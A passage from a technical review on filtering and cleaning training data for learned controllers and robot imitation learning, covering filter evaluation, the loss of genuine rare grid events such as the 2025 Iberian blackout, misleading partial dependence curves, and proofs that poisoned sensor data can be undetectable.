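H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) is the conditional entropy described earlier. The score is high when actions are varied but predictable from the state. It is one of the quality filters that failed in the box test, but it worked well in many of its developers' tests. In simulation, with 600 test runs per setting, filtering improved success at moving a can by more than 10% over training on all the data.

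Hejna and colleagues compared real-robot controllers trained on all the data, on a random half, and on the half that DemInf selected. The selected half beat the random half on both tasks with a single robot arm. But for putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data did slightly better than filtering, even though half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. They think this harder task needed the extra data to learn from camera images. They ran only 15 trials per controller.

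They also explain why they remove whole demonstrations instead of single samples. Free movement towards an object is easy to predict, but the moment when the gripper should close is not. In one data set, the score was lowest during the grasp, so a sample-by-sample filter would have deleted the part of the task the robot most needed to learn.

Later results are mixed. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports 93.3% success when training on the best half of the demonstrations. This is well above the success rate when training on all of them, but the data included failed attempts, which are obvious candidates for removal. *Learning from the Best* (2026) keeps the smoothest movements and reports a 16% improvement on the transport task with 50 of 300 demonstrations, averaged over three seeds.

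*CuraEval* (2026) tests several such filters, including one of the smoothness measures, and corrects for the number of comparisons. In its three main settings, training on filtered data was never significantly better than training on the full data. For moving a can, the success rate was about 99% with the best filters and 96.7% with the full data, but the difference was not significant after the correction. For placing the nut with one type of network, the rates were 67.5% and 67.2%. The tests could have missed useful improvements, because results varied considerably between training runs.

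A high success rate does not prove that removal has worked either. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) tries to remove the effect of bad demonstrations from robots already trained on them. In one experiment, the contaminated robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the reference robot in 19. Simple fine-tuning raised the contaminated robot's successes to 18, but an offline measure of the unwanted behaviour changed by only 4.6%. The behaviour depended on where a cup stood, so a test with only a few cup positions could miss it. Even 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. An inverter is easier to test because a simulator can run thousands of voltage sags overnight, but these tests cover only the kinds of sag that someone thought to include.

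### What a clearer explanation would be

Sahoo and colleagues want cleaning to make a controller easier to explain as well as safer. Smoother response curves are the easiest evidence of explainability to show, but also the least informative. For example, the network trained without voltage sags has a perfectly smooth curve for v_d because its output does not change with v_d at all.

Agreement with known physics is a better test. For the inverter, an engineer can measure how far the average curve and the individual curves are from the control law's straight line at each voltage. This test requires a known law, which engineers of buildings or process plants may not have.

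An engineer can also retrain the network several times on the same data and compare the curves. If the curves differ widely, each one partly reflects the random starting weights, and the engineer should not read much into its details. Removal may narrow the spread in normal operation and widen it in the range where samples were removed, so the engineer should report the spread separately for each voltage. Close agreement does not prove that the curves are correct, because ten networks trained on data without voltage sags might all produce the same flat line.

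The most direct test of the explanation is whether engineers can use the curves to predict what the controller will do in cases they haven't seen, such as a 40% sag at high current. A controller with a constant output would be very easy to predict, so the test should also cover the plant's behavior, including whether the current will stay within its limit. Sahoo and colleagues report no test of this kind.

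### Why the curves can mislead

Partial dependence curves are unreliable when inputs move together, as they often do in a controlled plant. The inverter's network receives both the current i_d and its reference, which the controller keeps almost equal in steady operation. To draw the curve for i_d, an engineer leaves the reference at its recorded value, say 20 A, and replaces the recorded current with values down to zero. This creates differences of up to 20 A between the two, although the recorded difference may rarely exceed 0.1 A. Most of the curve then describes conditions absent from the network's training data.

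The data hardly determine the slope of this curve. With the published gains, the direct response of m_d to i_d should be −0.001 per ampere of current error. If the network learned +0.001 instead, its output would be wrong by only 0.0002 at an error of 0.1 A, which is too small to notice in the fit, but it would push the current away from its reference. Two networks with the same score can therefore have slopes of opposite sign and behave very differently after a disturbance.

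Removal can make this worse. The samples that separate the current from its reference come from moments of change, such as the edge of a sag or a step in the reference. Rate-of-change limits and model residuals also tend to flag these samples. Removing them makes the two inputs even harder to tell apart, so the curves for both become less trustworthy, even if they look tidy.

The curves also depend on the records used to draw them. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) gives an example in which the curve for one input depends solely on how the other input is distributed. It also gives an upper limit on how far a change in the data can move the curve of a fixed model with bounded outputs. For simple deletion, the limit is the fraction of records removed times the output range. Deleting 10,000 of the inverter's 700,001 records, about 1.4%, moves the curve of an existing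 network by at most about 0.014 if its outputs span a range of 1, so any larger change after cleaning must come from retraining.

An attacker can exploit this dependence on the data. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki et al., 2021) shows that altering the data behind a partial dependence curve can change the curve while the model stays the same. A reassuring curve is therefore weak evidence about a controller if it comes from the same suspect archive. It is safer to compute every network's curve from one verified set of records, stored where an attacker cannot change them. This also makes the networks comparable, because all the curves average over the same conditions.

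Explanations may also be accurate for some conditions and poor for others. Cresswell cites Dai and colleagues, who found that common methods for explaining neural networks often describe the model's behaviour better for some groups of people than for others. The accuracy of explanations could likewise differ between normal operation and sags, and an average over all records would mostly reflect normal operation.

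### Clearer, or only simpler?

There is good reason to expect cleaner data to give clearer explanations. False records pair the same measurements with conflicting actions, so the network learns a compromise that matches no real rule. Random errors in an input also flatten the fitted slope. If the inverter's v_d normally varies by about 0.01 p.u. and the records contain no sags, the 5,000 alterations reduce the slope of a best-fit line by about 6%. Deleting exactly those samples would restore the slope, so the curve would describe the control law more accurately. Hejna and colleagues make the related point that actions are generally easier for an imitator to learn when they are more predictable from the state.

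A curve can also become simpler because the filter removed the difficult cases. This is hard to rule out when the filter deletes whatever the model predicts badly, because the remaining data will suit the model even if every deleted record was genuine. Ponzio and colleagues' filter removed ambiguous images from clean data sets, and the quality filters in the box test favored the smoother strategy, which no longer worked.

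An engineer can test whether removal improved the explanation of a particular controller by checking the new curves against the deleted records. If independent evidence shows that some of those records are genuine, the network and its explanation should still account for them. If they do not, the explanation is clearer only because it covers less. Neater curves do not justify approving the removal without this check.

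### Separating the filter from the smaller data set

A filter changes which samples the network learns from and also how many there are. To separate the two effects, an engineer should train the same network on all the data (A), on the filtered data (F), and on data from which the same number of samples has been removed at random (R). If the letters also stand for a measure of performance,

F − A = (F − R) + (R − A)

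Filtering affects performance through the choice of which samples to remove and through the smaller number that remain. In one of *CuraEval*'s settings, a filter that kept 75% of the demonstrations reached 82.4% success, compared with 76.3% for random removal and 79.7% for the full data. Choosing which demonstrations to remove raised success by 6.1 percentage points over random removal, while having fewer demonstrations lowered it by 3.4 points. The net gain of 2.7 points was not statistically significant.

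Repairing noisy data sometimes helps even when the samples treated as clean are chosen at random. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) labels some samples as clean and uses a model trained on them to repair noisy ones. When the "clean" half was chosen at random, the robot's success rate still improved to 51.2%. Without that comparison, this improvement would have been attributed to the filter that selects clean samples instead of to the repair.

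For the inverter, the random deletions should match the filter's in length as well as number. If the filter deletes a continuous tenth of a second, deleting a random continuous tenth of a second is a fairer comparison than deleting 10,000 scattered samples, which leaves almost identical neighbours in the file. All three networks should also get the same number of training updates, since a smaller data set otherwise means less training.

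The engineer should repeat the comparison with several sets of starting weights and several random selections of deleted samples. This takes little compute for a network with 92 weights, but it is harder for robots because each trial takes time. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) compares the full data with a filtered 60% using 20 trials of each robot. With so few trials, two success rates near 70% must differ by about 28 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

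If the engineer planted the bad samples, a fourth network trained with only those samples removed shows what a perfect filter could achieve. The engineer should test all the networks on the same fixed test set and the same scripted sags, and draw their curves from the same verified records.

A small test can miss real damage, so finding "no significant difference" does not prove that removal was harmless. *CuraEval* notes that claiming harmlessness requires choosing an acceptable loss in advance. For the inverter, that loss might be 1 A of additional peak current in a 50% sag, and it would take enough tests to rule out a larger increase.

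## Losing genuine rare operating conditions

A filter can evaluate a sample only by its values and their effect on a model, and a genuine sample from a rare condition often looks just like a false one in both respects. Wrongly deleting a rare sample also does the most harm, because the dataset may contain nothing similar, while a sample from normal operation has thousands of near-copies.

### Why rare samples look corrupted

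Many filters rank samples by their distance from the bulk of the data. Suppose the inverter's seven seconds of records contain a single 50% sag lasting 50 ms. At 100,000 samples a second, that is 5,000 samples, as many as Sahoo and colleagues altered. As with the range limits, the sag lies much further from the bulk than any altered normal sample, so these filters delete it first.

Ranking by model error has a similar problem early in training. Training reduces the average error, so a network learns common conditions first. In a toy model with one adjustable number for normal operation and another for sags, each training step shrinks the error in a condition by a fraction equal to half that condition's share of the samples. After 10 steps, the error in normal operation is down to 0.1% of its starting value, but the error in sags is still at 96%. The sag error takes 1,000 steps to fall to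 3%. A filter that measures errors too early will treat the sag samples as corrupt.

The third common sign is influence. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a score called self-influence, which measures how far a sample's own error falls when training gives that sample more weight. Ordinary samples score low because the rest of the data already supports them. Outliers and mislabelled samples both score high. With the notation used earlier for influence estimates, the score is

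s_i = ∇f_i · H⁻¹ · ∇f_i

In the five-sample log, the fifth sample scores 32.7² / 55, or about 19, and the next highest scores about 6. The score depends only on the recorded numbers, so it is the same whether the fifth sample is a logging error or a real emergency.

Published tests of self-influence mostly avoid this difficulty. *Integrated Influence* (2025) took 1,000 images from each of two standard datasets, flipped 10% of the labels at random and checked how well several scores found the flipped labels. Such a test measures how well a ranking finds planted errors, but not how many unusual, correctly labelled images it also puts near the top.

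### What a controller does where its data is missing

A controller still outputs a value when it meets an operating condition that a filter removed from its training data, and that value depends on the remaining data and the type of model. *Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model that does excellently on its test set can do very poorly in service if the two cover different conditions.

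Suppose a filter keeps only the records in which v_d is between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., and the grid voltage later falls to 0.5 p.u. A controller that looks up the most similar records will use those near 0.95 p.u. and output the m_d recorded there, which makes its output voltage about 147 V too high. A network of saturating neurons, whose outputs level off for extreme inputs, can also produce a nearly constant m_d, much like the controller trained without sags.

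Far enough beyond its training data, a network built from piecewise-linear neurons extrapolates in a straight line. This may work well on the inverter, because its control law is also a straight line. If the network's slope is 6% too shallow, the error at 0.5 p.u. is only about 10 V. But the extrapolation is right only if the same rule applies on both sides of the gap, which is not the case in the five-sample log because of the emergency reversal.

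### How a good overall score hides a lost sag

A filter that catches 99% of corrupted samples and keeps 99% of genuine ones can still delete more genuine samples than corrupted ones when genuine samples are far more common. Of the inverter's 700,001 samples, 5,000 are corrupted and the rest are genuine, so genuine samples outnumber corrupted ones by 139 to 1. The filter would remove 4,950 corrupted samples and about 6,950 genuine ones, which means 58% of its deletions would be mistakes.

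These mistaken deletions do little harm if they are scattered evenly. About 50 fall in the sag, and each deleted sample has nearly identical neighbours 10 microseconds away.

Now suppose another filter also catches 4,950 corrupted samples, but the only genuine data it flags is 60% of the sag, or 3,000 samples. It keeps 99.57% of all genuine samples, so it looks better than the first filter on every overall measure.

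| | Scattered mistakes | Mistakes in the sag |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted samples removed | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Genuine samples removed | 6,950 | 3,000 |
| Share of deletions that were mistakes | 58% | 38% |
| Genuine samples kept, overall | 99.00% | 99.57% |
| Genuine sag samples kept | 99% | 40% |

Only the last row shows the damage. An engineer should therefore count false removals separately for each operating condition c:

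false removal rate in c = genuine samples of c removed / all genuine samples of c

The highest of these rates matters more than their average. The same breakdown is useful wherever the law demands representative training data.

Even the deletion rate for a single operating condition can mislead, because it counts every sample equally. Suppose a filter deletes 3,000 of the 5,000 samples from a voltage sag. If the deletions are spread evenly, the remaining 2,000 samples still cover the whole sag. But if the filter deletes the first 30 ms, the training data will not show the voltage falling or the controller's first response to it. The engineer should also check which parts of each event remain.

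The 5,000 samples all come from one sag, so they reveal little about how the filter will treat the next one. To claim with 95% confidence that a filter ruins fewer than one sag in ten, an engineer would have to test it on 29 independent sags without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Few archives contain that many, so most of the test cases would have to come from a simulator.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

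On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, this was the first blackout in the continental grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade as voltage rose. As each generator disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and made others disconnect. A filter that had learned its limits from earlier European records would have had no example of such an event.

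Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's account, gives the normal range for the 400 kV network as 375 to 435 kV. In the last seconds before the collapse, the voltage at the Valdecaballeros substation exceeded 480 kV, or 1.2 p.u. About four seconds later, the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 1 kV. Although both readings were correct, a range check would probably delete the first as a spike, and a test for runs of zeros would delete what followed as a logger failure. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that parts of Spain had no electricity for as long as 16 hours, so genuine zeros could fill many records.

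Red Eléctrica recorded only two overvoltage trips on its transmission network that day, both during the collapse. The first disconnected a 220 kV line near Madrid because a voltage transformer at the Loeches substation had measured one phase incorrectly. The second, three seconds later at Valdecaballeros, was caused by a real overvoltage. The size and timing of the two readings would not have been enough to tell which one was an error.

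The early signs of trouble were small. At 12:03, a 0.6 Hz oscillation began moving voltages by up to 30 kV. Red Eléctrica later found traces of the same oscillation going back to 10:30, at a very low magnitude. Data cleaning that treats small fluctuations as noise would have erased those traces.

### The Blue Cut Fire disturbance of 2016

A single record can also contain both a real event and a false measurement. On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California repeatedly short-circuited transmission lines. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, investigates the worst of these faults. Protection equipment cleared it within about 42 ms, but the grid still lost 1,178 MW of solar generation.

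About 700 MW disconnected because inverters measured a grid frequency below 57 Hz and tripped almost at once, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. An inverter tracks the angle of the grid voltage with a circuit or program called a phase-locked loop, and calculates the frequency from how fast the angle changes. The short circuit made the angle jump. A backward jump of 11 degrees, averaged over 10 ms, looks like a drop of 3 Hz, because 3 Hz × 0.01 s is 0.03 of a full turn, or about 11 degrees.

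About 450 MW more stopped correctly, because the voltage really was too low during the fault. Many inverters pause their current when the voltage is below 0.9 or above 1.1 p.u. (NERC attributes roughly another 100 MW to overcurrent protection and could not explain it.) If a model were trained to imitate these inverters using only voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., its training data would not show that they behave differently below 0.9 p.u.

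A filter that can only keep or discard a whole record must either lose a genuine voltage sag or keep the false frequency recorded with it. The jump in phase angle can also disturb the inverter's d and q voltages, because the phase-locked loop sets the rotating frame in which the controller calculates them. If the frame is 11 degrees behind, a healthy voltage of 1 p.u. appears as a v_d of 0.98 and a v_q of 0.19, although v_q is normally about zero.

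Flagging individual values is better than flagging whole records, because an engineer could then keep the voltages and replace the frequency with one from a meter elsewhere on the grid. The recorded action also needs attention because nobody would want a new controller to copy it, even though it accurately shows what the inverter did. One manufacturer involved agreed to have its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency.

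Such faults recur over the life of a grid but take up very little of any log. NERC lists eleven between August 2016 and May 2017. The ten with known durations lasted 34 to 58 ms each. An inverter that had recorded all eleven would have about half a second of fault data from nearly nine months, or one sample in roughly 45 million. *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, covers four more disturbances in 2024. In the largest for which it gives a figure, protection cleared the fault normally, but the fault still led to the loss of 1,046 MW.

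### Checking against other evidence

The most direct way to test a suspect value is to compare it with readings from independent sensors. This works very well for frequency because it is nearly the same across a synchronous grid. A network of frequency meters showed that the 57 Hz reading was false.

Voltage differs from place to place on a grid, so disagreement between two voltage meters is much weaker evidence of bad data. When a transformer in Granada disconnected 355 MW during the Iberian cascade, the voltage on its 400 kV side was below 418 kV and within limits. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage on the generators' side was too high at the same moment, because the transformer's ratio had not adjusted quickly enough. If that is right, a filter that checked the generators' readings against the nearest transmission meter would have deleted genuine overvoltage readings.

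Sensors also have to be present and fast enough to record the event. Red Eléctrica had no phasor measurements from the two substations where the next 727 MW disconnected, so it relied on slower control-room data and a neighbouring substation. The control-room system at Blue Cut took about one reading every four seconds. A 42 ms fault falls between two such readings 99% of the time, so a sag's absence from that system's data is no reason to delete it from the inverter's file.

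Event logs and relay records (the files that protection equipment saves when it operates) help identify genuine disturbances because they show when equipment tripped and often which limit it had reached. But a trip confirms only that the equipment received a certain measurement. The relay at Loeches operated on a false voltage, and the inverters at Blue Cut on a false frequency. A filter that kept every sample with a matching trip would have kept both errors.

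Relay settings also differ. Power Magazine notes that some Spanish generators had overvoltage limits set below the required values, so an "overvoltage" trip did not always mean that the grid had exceeded its limits. Sometimes the record does not explain a trip. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the expert panel could not establish why most of the generators in one stage of the cascade disconnected. Milder voltage sags often trip nothing and may leave no log entry.

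Replaying recorded waveforms can settle some of the remaining cases. After Blue Cut, manufacturers played waveforms from fault recorders at nearby substations into their inverters. One inverter model measured a frequency close to 57 Hz, which reproduced and explained the error. For the inverter in the running example, a real voltage sag should also have affected the currents. An engineer could therefore feed the suspect voltage into a simulation of the controller and filter, then compare the simulated currents with the recorded ones.

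Checking a record against a simulation requires a detailed waveform, the controller's state before the event, and an accurate model of the equipment and the grid. Investigators often lack an accurate model, which is why the Iberian panel recommended saving a snapshot of the shared grid model immediately after any major event. A mismatch can mean that the record is false or that the simulator is wrong, and simulators are usually least tested in extreme conditions. A match shows that the event could have happened as recorded, but does not prove that it did.

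### Telling unusual samples from wrong ones

Recent research on image labels looks for differences in how a network learns its training samples. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracks the uncertainty of each prediction during training. Early on, uncertainty is similar for correctly and incorrectly labelled images. Later, it falls for correct labels and stays high for wrong ones. But uncertainty alone does not reliably separate wrong labels from correct labels on difficult images.

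The study therefore also records whether the network's prediction matches the given label. Among correctly labeled images, the prediction usually matches throughout training for easy images but only some of the time for difficult ones. For wrong labels, the prediction mostly continues to differ from the label.

A controller has no class labels, but an engineer could track each sample's residual in the same way. In the toy model above, the sag's error eventually falls to 3% of its starting value. The error of an altered voltage stays the same, because random shifts up and down cancel out and leave no consistent pattern to learn. The inverter's network is also far too small to memorise 5,000 separate errors.

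Unlike random errors, the sag's samples agree with one another, which helps to tell the two apart. This difference is unreliable in two cases. A badly calibrated sensor produces thousands of errors that all agree, and the network learns them as easily as it learns a sag. A genuine condition with only a handful of samples may never get enough weight in training for its error to fall.

Some methods divide training samples into two groups even when the data do not support that division. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) uses six numbers to summarize how each sample's loss changes during training, then clusters the samples into two groups, correct and incorrect. On eye photographs used to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a network trained on the refined data was more accurate. But with only two groups, a difficult image with a correct label has to be grouped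 with either the easy images or the errors.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) instead improves the model's confidence scores. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibrated scores are easier to interpret when searching for errors. The study assumes that every input has exactly one correct class. The inverter's data have no close equivalent to a single correct class, because two genuine records with the same six inputs can have different values of m_d if their accumulated errors differ.

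The results are encouraging, but they come from classification tasks. An inverter produces long sequences of nearly identical records, and nobody appears to have tested whether these methods keep the records of voltage sags in such data.

### A separate threshold for each condition

A single threshold can produce the 60% loss described above. Suppose a network's errors in m_d have a standard deviation of 0.002 in normal operation and 0.02 in the sag, which is harder to fit. A threshold of 0.01 is five standard deviations in normal operation, so the filter flags almost no genuine samples there. In the sag, the same threshold is half a standard deviation, so the filter flags 62% of genuine samples if the errors follow a normal distribution.

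Setting each threshold at three standard deviations gives 0.006 for normal operation and 0.06 for the sag. The filter now flags only about 14 of the 5,000 genuine sag samples. It also catches roughly 89% of the alterations in normal operation, instead of 81%, though it removes about 1,900 good samples there. However, it misses nearly all alterations within the sag, because they shift the residual by at most 0.054.

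The engineer also has to sort the samples by operating condition before filtering. It is safer to sort by something other than the suspect measurement, such as whether the recorded m_d fell along with v_d. If any v_d below 0.96 p.u. counts as a sag, someone who lowers a normal reading from 1 to 0.95 moves it into the sag group, where its residual of 0.054 passes.

Thresholds for rare conditions are based on very little data, and an engineer can learn little from one sag about how much sags vary. They are also hard to transfer between applications. Ponzio and colleagues criticise an earlier image filter because its fixed uncertainty threshold had to be adjusted for each one. Grid thresholds are hard to transfer too. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the blackout investigation, gives the upper voltage limit on the 400 kV network as 435 kV in Spain and 420 kV in Portugal.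 A reading of 430 kV is therefore normal in Spain but abnormal in Portugal. The panel also wants Spain to adopt the lower limit, and an engineer who then applied it to old records would flag voltages that were permitted at the time.

### Quarantine and expert review

An engineer can quarantine flagged samples instead of deleting them, moving them to a separate store and leaving them out of training until someone has examined them. Genuine samples flagged by mistake can then be restored. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* proposes that senior physicians review the images it flags, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* uses its ranking to choose samples for people to inspect.

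The filter whose mistakes are scattered flags about 11,900 samples. Reviewing them at one minute each would take almost 200 hours, and an engineer could rarely tell from a single 10-microsecond record whether it is genuine.

Reviewing stretches of time makes more sense than reviewing individual flags. The 11,900 scattered flags amount to fewer than two per millisecond, while a filter that deletes 60% of a sag produces about 60 flags per millisecond for 50 ms. An engineer could therefore let the filter delete isolated samples automatically, since the neighbouring samples still record the condition, and examine any millisecond with more than 20 flags. The engineer would then review the whole sag as one case, together with its currents, relay records and readings from neighbouring meters.

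This rule suits the inverter because it records so quickly. In a building that logs one temperature every five minutes, a single sample may be the only record of an event, so automatic deletion would be much riskier.

Experts can also fail to reach a conclusion. ENTSO-E's 49-member panel could not explain many of the Iberian disconnections, and a plant engineer with a ten-year-old log will often have less evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the engineer can train one network with the quarantined samples and one without, then run both through the same simulated sags. If the networks behave alike, the decision about whether to keep the samples can wait. If they differ, the engineer should design the controller's safety limits for both possibilities instead of guessing whether the samples are genuine.

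### Refilling the gaps with simulated samples

If genuine records of a condition are missing or too doubtful to use, a simulator can generate replacements. Stiasny and colleagues used simulated data to train a network to predict a stability margin, a measure of how quickly small disturbances die away, for a planned wind-power hub in the North Sea. Extra samples are most useful near the boundary between stable and unstable operation, but most randomly chosen operating points lie far from it.

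One of their techniques, the directed walk, starts from a known operating point, calculates which change in the inputs would bring it closer to the boundary, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Another technique uses a partly trained network to guess which points lie near the boundary. The guesses can be wrong, so the physical model recalculates each point before it joins the training set. For the inverter, an engineer could search in the same way for the sags that bring the current closest to its limit.

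A targeted search is necessary because covering every combination takes too long. Stiasny and colleagues point out that ten values for each of ten inputs give 10 billion cases. At ten values each, the inverter's six inputs give a million cases. But the outcome of a sag also depends on the accumulated errors of the two current loops, the strength of the grid and the angle at which the sag begins, and these four quantities bring the total to 10 billion.

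Each simulated state also needs a correct action. For the inverter, the original PI controller can supply one. Finding one is harder when the records show human operators' decisions, because nobody can ask the operators about thousands of simulated states.

A simulator contains only the events and equipment that its designers thought to include. According to Power Magazine, Spain's automatic defence plans were designed mainly for falling frequency and could not stop a cascade that began with high voltage. Training data generated from the same assumptions would have had the same gap. Red Eléctrica suspects that the 0.6 Hz oscillation came from a control fault inside a solar plant, and a simulator in which every plant works correctly would not produce such a fault.

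The simulated measurements can also be too clean. If the simulator gives the controller the true grid frequency during every sag, the controller never learns what to do when its phase-locked loop outputs 57 Hz. The simulation therefore has to include the sensors and signal processing along with the grid.

If the archive contains only one trustworthy voltage sag, it may be more useful for testing than for training. The engineer can train the controller on simulated sags, then check whether its response to the recorded voltages agrees with the control law. A large error would show that the simulated sags differ from the real one in a way that affects the controller. More simulation could not reveal this difference.

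## Poisoning that the data alone cannot reveal

Investigators needed evidence from outside the suspect records to explain the false frequency at Blue Cut and the false voltage at Loeches. Shinohara and colleagues prove that deliberate tampering sometimes cannot be detected without such evidence. An altered file can match, number for number, one that a plant could produce without tampering, so a filter that reads only the file cannot tell them apart. This matters because published studies, such as *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, show that poisoned data can destabilize a controller built from them.

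### What the proofs assume

The plant is linear and its measurements contain no noise:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

y(k) = C·x(k)

Here x is the plant's internal state, u the control action, y the sensor readings and k the time step. The matrix C determines how each sensor responds to the state. The engineer knows none of the three matrices and must design the controller from stored actions and readings.

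The stored actions and some of the stored readings are protected data, which the attacker cannot alter. The other readings are unprotected. The engineer knows which readings are protected, but not whether anyone has altered the rest. The attacker knows the plant, its state and all the data, and can change any unprotected reading by any amount. Shinohara and colleagues admit that such an attacker is unrealistic, but they want to know what an engineer can guarantee in the worst case. They also assume that measurements are clean once the controller is running.

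Engineers could control an inverter in this way, which would make it depend directly on its stored data. Huang, Coulson and colleagues (2019) used DeePC, the method that recombines recorded trajectories, to remove oscillations from a simulated converter and stabilize an unstable system in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Grid-Connected Power Converters*. They warn that the method may scale poorly to high-order systems. *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) develops the idea as an alternative to conventional control loops, which engineers often tune on an oversimplified model of the grid.

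### One file, two plants

Suppose a plant has one sensor, and its data file shows that an action of 1 raised the reading from 0 to 1 and an action of 2 then raised it to 3. In plant A, each unit of action raises the reading by 1, and the file is accurate. In plant B, each unit raises it by 2, so the true readings were 0, 2 and 6, but the file records half of each value. Both plants therefore have the same file, with readings of 0, 1 and 3.

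A controller designed from this file might set its action to minus the reading, which cancels any deviation in plant A in one step. In plant B, the same action has twice the effect, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1, then 1 again, and never dies out.

The first proposition generalises this example. If D₀ is an honest dataset with at least one nonzero reading, and at least one sensor's file is unprotected, there is another plant and an alteration of its records that produce a dataset D with

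D = D₀

A detector is a rule that takes a dataset and returns a verdict, so it must return the same verdict for both:

detector(D) = detector(D₀)

A detector that clears an honest file therefore also clears a poisoned one. To catch every poisoned file, it would have to flag every honest file with a nonzero reading. The same argument applies to any rule for identifying the altered sensors. Knowing that the attacker has altered only one sensor's file does not help.

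The proposition implies that no one can certify that the file is clean using the file alone. It does not establish how often filters fail in practice.

### Why extra sensors may not settle it

In the bad-data test for power grids, three meters read 1.00, 1.01 and 1.06 p.u., and the third failed. The test could reject that reading because all three meters were known to measure the same voltage, so their readings should have agreed. If nobody knows where each meter connects to the grid, the third may be correct and measuring a point where the voltage is 5% higher.

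When the measurement model is known, the sensor redundancy needed to recover a plant's state despite an attack can be stated exactly. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) defines a plant as s-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after any s sensors are removed. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), without noise, the state can be estimated exactly with k attacked sensors if and only if the plant is 2k-sparse observable.

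Five meters on the same voltage satisfy this condition for k = 2, because any one of them is enough after the other four are removed. If two meters give false readings, the three correct readings form a majority. With four meters, two false readings that agree produce a tie. In general, nobody can reliably reconstruct the state once half or more of the sensors are under attack. The review *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) adds that it is realistic to assume the same sensors stay under attack throughout, since gaining control of a sensor takes time.

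Without the model, these counts give no certainty. The readings from a hundred unprotected sensors could all be unaltered, or some could have been altered to match a different plant, and the number of sensors does not show which is true.

A similar result holds for backdoor attacks in machine learning, in which someone plants training examples that make a model open to later manipulation. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that planted examples are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless one makes assumptions about the structure of the training data. Existing defences depend on such assumptions, often without stating them. The paper explicitly assumes that the attack is the strongest feature in the data, and from this derives a detector with guarantees. That assumption would be risky for the inverter, because the strongest feature in its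 data could well be a genuine voltage sag.

### What the unprotected records are worth

Even if the engineer cannot tell whether the unprotected readings are honest, they might still seem to narrow down what the plant could be. The second proposition says they do not. Let D_S be the protected data, Σ_S(D_S) the set of all plants that could have produced it, and Σ(D) the set of plants that could have produced the full dataset, allowing for any alteration of the unprotected part. Then

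Σ(D) = Σ_S(D_S)

Any plant that fits the protected data would have produced particular readings on its unprotected sensors. If the recorded readings differ from these, an attacker could have caused the difference, so unprotected readings cannot rule out any plant.

Suppose a boiler's pressure records are protected from tampering but its temperature records are not. The recorded temperature rises by 10 °C whenever the burner opens by one step. Because an attacker could have altered the temperature records, the data cannot rule out a boiler that heats up by 20 °C per step, or one that cools down, as long as that behavior fits the pressure records.

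The third proposition draws the consequence for design. Let 𝒜 be a method that turns data into a controller, θ a candidate plant and L the loss when that controller runs that plant. With ỹ_U standing for the unprotected readings,

min over 𝒜 of max over ỹ_U and θ of L(𝒜(D_S, ỹ_U), θ) = min over 𝒜_S of max over θ of L(𝒜_S(D_S), θ)

where θ ranges over Σ_S(D_S), and 𝒜_S is a method that uses only protected data. Using everything cannot give a worse result than using the protected data alone, because a method is free to ignore the rest. It cannot give a better worst-case result either, because the attacker may have replaced all the unprotected readings with zeros, which contain no information. Ignoring the unprotected data is therefore optimal in the worst case.

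The equation is less helpful when the loss includes an unprotected output. Nothing in the file limits how strongly such an output might respond, so the worst-case loss can be infinite for every controller. Ignoring the unprotected data is then optimal only because every choice has the same worst-case loss.

The fourth proposition concerns hard limits, such as a maximum temperature. It assumes that the protected readings determine the plant's state and that at least one protected sensor would show a nonzero reading when the controller takes over. Under these assumptions, if the limit applies to an unprotected output, some plant in Σ(D) violates it. The file is therefore not enough to prove that the real plant is safe, even if it is.

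In the proof, the violation occurs as the controller takes over, before its first action can have any effect, so a better controller could not prevent it. A live reading from the unprotected sensor could expose the violation at once, but the proposition concerns only what designs based on stored data can guarantee.

Shinohara and colleagues derive a design principle from this, which is to protect the records of every output that has a hard safety limit. The protected outputs must also be enough to determine the plant's whole state, a property called observability. For a pendulum on a moving cart, the angle alone is not enough, because the pendulum swings in the same way wherever the cart is. Protection can mean encryption, authentication or physical security. Protecting everything is often too expensive, so engineers can use these two requirements to choose what to protect first.

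### Reconstruction in place of deletion

The remedy, Secure DeePC, starts by running the plant on protected data alone. It solves the usual DeePC problem without the rows for unprotected outputs, and enforces limits only on the actions and the protected outputs. It also adds a small random signal to each action, and plans the action within a slightly narrower range so that the sum stays within the real limits.

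Meanwhile, the controller collects clean live readings from all the sensors, including those whose stored records are suspect. It uses them to learn how the unprotected outputs depend on everything else:

y_U(k) = F·ζ(k)

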